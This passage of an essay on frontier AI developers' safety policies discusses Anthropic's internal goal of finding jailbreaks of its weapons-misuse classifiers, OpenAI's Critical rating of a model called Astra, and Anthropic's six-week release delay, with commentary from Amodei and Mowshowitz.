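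There is some evidence that goals can motivate a company without the threat of a pause. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company aimed to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. It reported reaching this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, and it judged the result itself.

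Anthropic changed its policy and its models at the same time, so nobody can say whether the new Risk Reports are more candid than reports under the old policy would have been. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, which shows that a company will sometimes announce a very unwelcome result even when its policy attaches consequences to it. But those consequences were adjustable, because OpenAI could choose how to reduce the risk.

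Developers with discretion do not always choose the mildest response. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for them. Anthropic also restricted its own employees' use of one model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could continue if progress was unsatisfactory in January. The company accepted the commercial cost of these steps even though its published policy did not clearly require them.

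It did not stop development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable." In the spring, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at an important sacrifice. Two days after the announcement, he wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the company sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice and sometimes does not. Six weeks is a short delay, and Anthropic will decide for itself when the classifiers are good enough to end it.
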